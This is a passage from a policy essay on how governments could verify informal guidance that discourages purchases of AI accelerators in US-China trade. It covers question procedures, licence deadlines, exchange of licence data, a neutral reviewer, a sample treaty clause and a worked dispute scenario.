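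This duty covers only measures that China has to publish, so an official who considers a telephone call mere advice could reply that no measure exists. A compute agreement should let one government describe a reported instruction and require the other to confirm, deny or correct it. The question should cover anything that officials "asked, advised or told" companies to do, because a ministry that had only advised against buying a chip could truthfully deny banning it. The government replying should answer for all its agencies, or the industry ministry could deny an instruction that the internet regulator gave.

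The September 2025 report about Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D was specific enough to turn into an easy question, unlike the report about the H20 notices. Chinese officials could ignore reporters' questions in both cases because they had no obligation to reply. They would have had to reply to another government, and the dispute over anti-suit injunctions showed that a complainant can use two letters to prove a refusal to answer.

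A thirty-day deadline is reasonable for trade. The Vienna Document, a set of agreements on military transparency in Europe, gives a state 48 hours to explain unusual military activity to a worried neighbour. That would leave a trade ministry little time to find out what its own staff had said.

A written denial has some value even if it is false. Companies can show it to the next official who tells them not to buy, and the other government can use it later if evidence of the instruction comes out.

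### Deadlines for licences

Under the WTO's agreement on import licensing, governments should normally decide applications within 30 days if they consider them individually, or 60 days if they consider them together. Applicants who are refused can ask for the reasons. A stronger version would treat an application as approved if the deadline passes without a decision. American export licensing has used a similar rule between departments. Under a 1995 executive order, if the Commerce Department consults another department about an application and that department doesn't respond within 30 days, it is treated as having no objection.

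Argentina's import declarations show how officials can get around a rule that approves applications automatically after a deadline. According to the WTO Appellate Body, a declaration cleared if no agency objected within a set period. But the legislation did not identify all the agencies that could object, the criteria they would use, or everything they might ask for. An agency could therefore meet the deadline by objecting, and then demand whatever it liked. A treaty should let officials pause the deadline only once, in writing, and only to request information on a published list. The period should also start when the company applies. China's 45 working days for rare-earth licences began only when officials accepted an application, so they could delay before the deadline began to run.

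Automatic approval suits imports better than exports. If Chinese officials let in an H200 by mistake, they can still tell its owner not to use it. American officials cannot recall one from China, and they are unlikely to agree to release 75,000 of them because BIS has a backlog. For exports, it is more realistic to require officials to give the applicant written reasons for any delay.

A 60-day limit on import decisions would have required China to either approve the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong or refuse them in writing. Outsiders would then have known whether China was holding them back. They would still not have learned about companies that never applied because officials had told them not to.

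### Exchanging licence data

To find those companies, the two governments would have to compare their records. The import licensing agreement already requires a government to tell others, on request, how many licences it has granted recently and how it divided them among supplying countries. Members of export control groups notify each other of refusals. A compute agreement could go further by requiring a monthly table of the chips companies applied for, the chips officials approved or refused, and the waiting times. The table should include applications that companies reduced or withdrew, perhaps after a hint from an official.

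For one quarter, B's table might show export licences for 70,000 chips, while A's table shows import applications for 12,000, all approved within 20 days. Nobody has applied to import the other 58,000 chips, a gap that A's approval record alone would not reveal. Either the buyers have lost interest or somebody has discouraged them, and B can ask A to explain the gap.

With real tables in 2026, Chinese officials could have seen signs of the apparent American cap on each buyer months before Congress released its figures. American officials could have learned how many import applications China had received before the first deliveries in August.

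A government could falsify its table, but it would risk being caught in some lies. If A reported that a company had never applied to import chips that B had licensed, the seller in B might have a copy of the application. A would find it easier to call the applications "preliminary enquiries" and leave them out. The agreement should therefore count any written request to import as an application, whatever the ministry calls it.

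### Hearing from companies

China's WTO accession protocol requires it to let companies report uneven application of trade rules to the national authorities and appeal against decisions "without penalty". GATT Article X also requires independent review of customs decisions. *Do Private Actors Have Rights under the WTO?*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, describes Article X as the only GATT provision that recognises private parties' right to challenge officials, but finds that governments have implemented it inadequately. A company that uses either route must complain about officials to other officials of the same state.

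American companies can complain to their own government instead. In 2026 USTR invited comments on China's compliance with its WTO commitments, including those on transparency. But USTR negotiates with China, so Beijing has little reason to trust USTR's account of what companies said.

A neutral reviewer appointed by both governments would be more credible. Baker and colleagues favour narrowly scoped, confidential programmes through which staff can report violations of AI rules, but warn that the results would depend on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. That is a serious problem for spoken guidance, because sometimes only one official and one manager know about it, so the official would know who had reported it if the manager did.

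The reviewer could reduce this risk by interviewing every large buyer at regular intervals, so that attending an interview reveals nothing. He could also wait to report an instruction until at least three unrelated companies had described it. If A has ten large buyers, its officials would then know only that at least three of the ten had talked. Under this rule, however, the reviewer could never report an instruction given to a single company.

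After the January meetings on the H200, readers of the press reports could not tell whether the witnesses' accounts were independent. Such a reviewer could have said whether they were without identifying the witnesses.

### What silence means, and when to talk

An adverse inference from silence is weak when a government is habitually secretive, but an agreement can make it stronger. If both sides have promised to answer questions and agreed that silence counts against them, an innocent government has a good reason to reply. In a hypothetical case, B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A gave an instruction. If 40 per cent of guilty governments and 10 per cent of innocent ones would stay silent, A's silence raises the probability to 80 per cent.

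A guilty government would then be more likely to lie than to stay silent. The agreement should therefore punish a false denial more severely than an instruction the government admits to.

As a fallback, the two sides could agree to consult whenever fewer than half of the chips licensed for export over six months arrive within the next three months. This rule would have required a consultation in September for the licences that BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026, because the first reported deliveries in mainland China came only in August. A shortfall would not be a breach, so A's officials would have less reason to telephone companies and tell them to buy. But they could still avoid consultations by letting in just over half of the chips, all for one favoured company.

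The United States and China already have a forum for such talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026) reports that a council set up to deal with trade concerns met by video link on 13 November. The article mentions tariffs and farm trade but not chips.

### A sample clause

The following invented clause combines these terms for accelerator licences. It lets each state restrict as much trade as it likes, as long as it discloses the restriction.

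1. A party may restrict or discourage trade in listed accelerators, in writing or in speech, only after it has published the restriction or notified the other party in confidence. It must publish or withdraw a confidential restriction within six months.
2. If a party asks about a reported instruction and gives the approximate date, the agency and the product, the other must confirm, deny or correct the report within 21 days on behalf of its whole government. It must send any denial to all large buyers and sellers on its territory.
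3. A party must decide import applications within 60 days of receiving them, failing which the applicant may import the chips. It must decide export applications within 90 days or give the applicant written reasons for the delay.
4. Each month the parties exchange, in confidence, the quantities in all applications, approvals, refusals, reductions and withdrawals, with waiting times.
5. A reviewer whom both parties appoint interviews all large buyers and sellers in private twice a year and reports without naming them.
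6. If a party does not answer under paragraph 2 or withholds data under paragraph 4, the reviewer presumes that the reported instruction exists until that party shows otherwise.
7. If fewer than half of the accelerators licensed for export in six months arrive within the next three, the parties consult within 30 days. A shortfall alone is not a breach.

### When companies report an instruction and the ministry denies it

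In early April the reviewer interviews A's eight large cloud companies. Five describe a meeting on 3 March at which ministry officials told them not to buy B's accelerators unless necessary. He reports this without naming anyone. B, whose orders have collapsed, sends A a question. Eighteen days later A replies that the meeting was a routine discussion of supply and that nobody told companies what to buy.

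A has answered in time, so the presumption in paragraph 6 does not apply. Its denial is weak evidence that no instruction exists. If B was 75 per cent sure beforehand that the instruction existed, and thinks that 80 per cent of guilty governments and all innocent ones would deny it, its estimate should fall only to 71 per cent.

The next step, which requires A to send its denial to all eight companies, is more useful. If no official gave the instruction, sending the letter does A no harm. If a junior official spoke without permission, the letter corrects the mistake. If the ministry is lying, it has now told its companies in writing that they may buy. It could phone them again and tell them to ignore the letter, but then eight companies would have a second instruction to describe to the reviewer.

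If orders recover within two months, B has what it wanted and need not prove who lied. B thinks orders would stay low in 80 per cent of cases where officials were still discouraging purchases, and in 40 per cent of cases where they were not, because demand might be weak anyway. If orders do stay low, the odds that officials are still discouraging purchases therefore double, and the probability rises to 83 per cent. If B considers a false accusation three times as bad as a missed breach, it needs a probability of 75 per cent before accusing A, and 83 per cent exceeds that.

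The reviewer still could not say exactly what officials meant by "necessary", but he would not need to, because any unannounced request to avoid B's chips is a breach under this clause. Delay is a bigger problem, since the next interviews are in October, seven months after the meeting, and China's reported policy on the H200 changed in about the same length of time. The parties could let the reviewer repeat his interviews within 60 days of any denial.

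### The case for keeping guidance informal

Officials who regulate informally can act quickly, treat companies differently and change their minds. When Chinese companies ran short of training chips in the summer of 2026, officials could let in some H200s without amending a law. A published ban would have taken longer to relax, and the officials who wrote it might have had to defend it first.

Informality also lets a government retreat without losing face. China could release Australian coal in 2021 without announcing that it had given in, because it had never announced a ban. The other side may benefit too, because it is under less pressure to retaliate when it can ignore an unofficial restriction. The political scientist Austin Carson argued in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rival states sometimes keep quiet about each other's covert military action for this reason. American officials knew during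 the Korean War that Soviet pilots were fighting American pilots, but did not publicise it. Chip purchases are very different from aerial combat, but a president who has just announced a trade truce may also prefer not to acknowledge publicly that the other side is breaking it.

This is a good argument against immediate publication, but it is less persuasive against telling the other government in confidence, so the sample clause allows six months of secrecy. Under that clause, China could have notified the United States of its H200 restriction in January, eased it in July, and never published the original version. The drawback is that companies and other countries, which have their own rights under GATT Article X, would not see the restriction. The sample clause could not cancel those rights.

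Critics could also say that publication duties merely push guidance into speech, where it is harder to find. After the 1988 ruling, Japan kept its request to chipmakers but put it in more general terms, and China kept many administrative controls after removing the quotas it had promised to remove. But USTR wrote in 1998 that China "still" maintained these controls, which suggests that many were older than the promise and had not replaced the quotas. Spoken guidance may also be less effective. A minister can telephone eight cloud companies, but hundreds of customs officers will not apply an unwritten rule consistently for long.

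### Secrets, retaliation and reciprocity

Licence data could reveal which companies are building large data centres and how badly they need chips. Hungary raised a similar concern in GATT in the early 1980s, when other members asked it to publish product lists attached to its trade agreements with communist countries. It replied that often only one company made a product, so publishing the lists would weaken that company's bargaining position. Replacing company names with codes would not help much in the chip trade, because there are so few large buyers.

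For chips that need an export licence, however, the exporting government already knows the buyers, so China would mainly be revealing its own decisions about those buyers. Governments could also keep the monthly figures from sellers, who might otherwise raise their prices. They could leave out military buyers if both sides agreed on how to define them, but this exception would need a numerical limit because states could easily use it to hide purchases.

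Retaliation against companies is harder to prevent. The sample clause could forbid it, as China's protocol does for appeals, but an official can punish a company by delaying an unrelated permit without giving a reason. B would then have to verify a second unwritten act to protect its witnesses to the first. Anonymity would protect witnesses better than a promise not to retaliate, but some managers will reasonably decide that even anonymity doesn't protect them enough.

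China would also have reason to reject duties that applied only to it. Under the 1992 memorandum, both governments had to administer their trade rules fairly, but only China had to publish its guidance. The legal scholar Qin describes parts of China's accession protocol as "WTO-plus", meaning they go beyond the WTO's ordinary rules.

A reciprocal clause would have required the United States to notify China of the letter requiring Nvidia to get licences for sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. American officials would worry that such letters reveal what their intelligence agencies know, for example about a particular supercomputer, but they could limit the notice to the product, date and effect, and withhold the reasons. BIS would also have to send China monthly figures from licence files that American law keeps confidential, so Congress might have to amend the law before the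 United States could sign.
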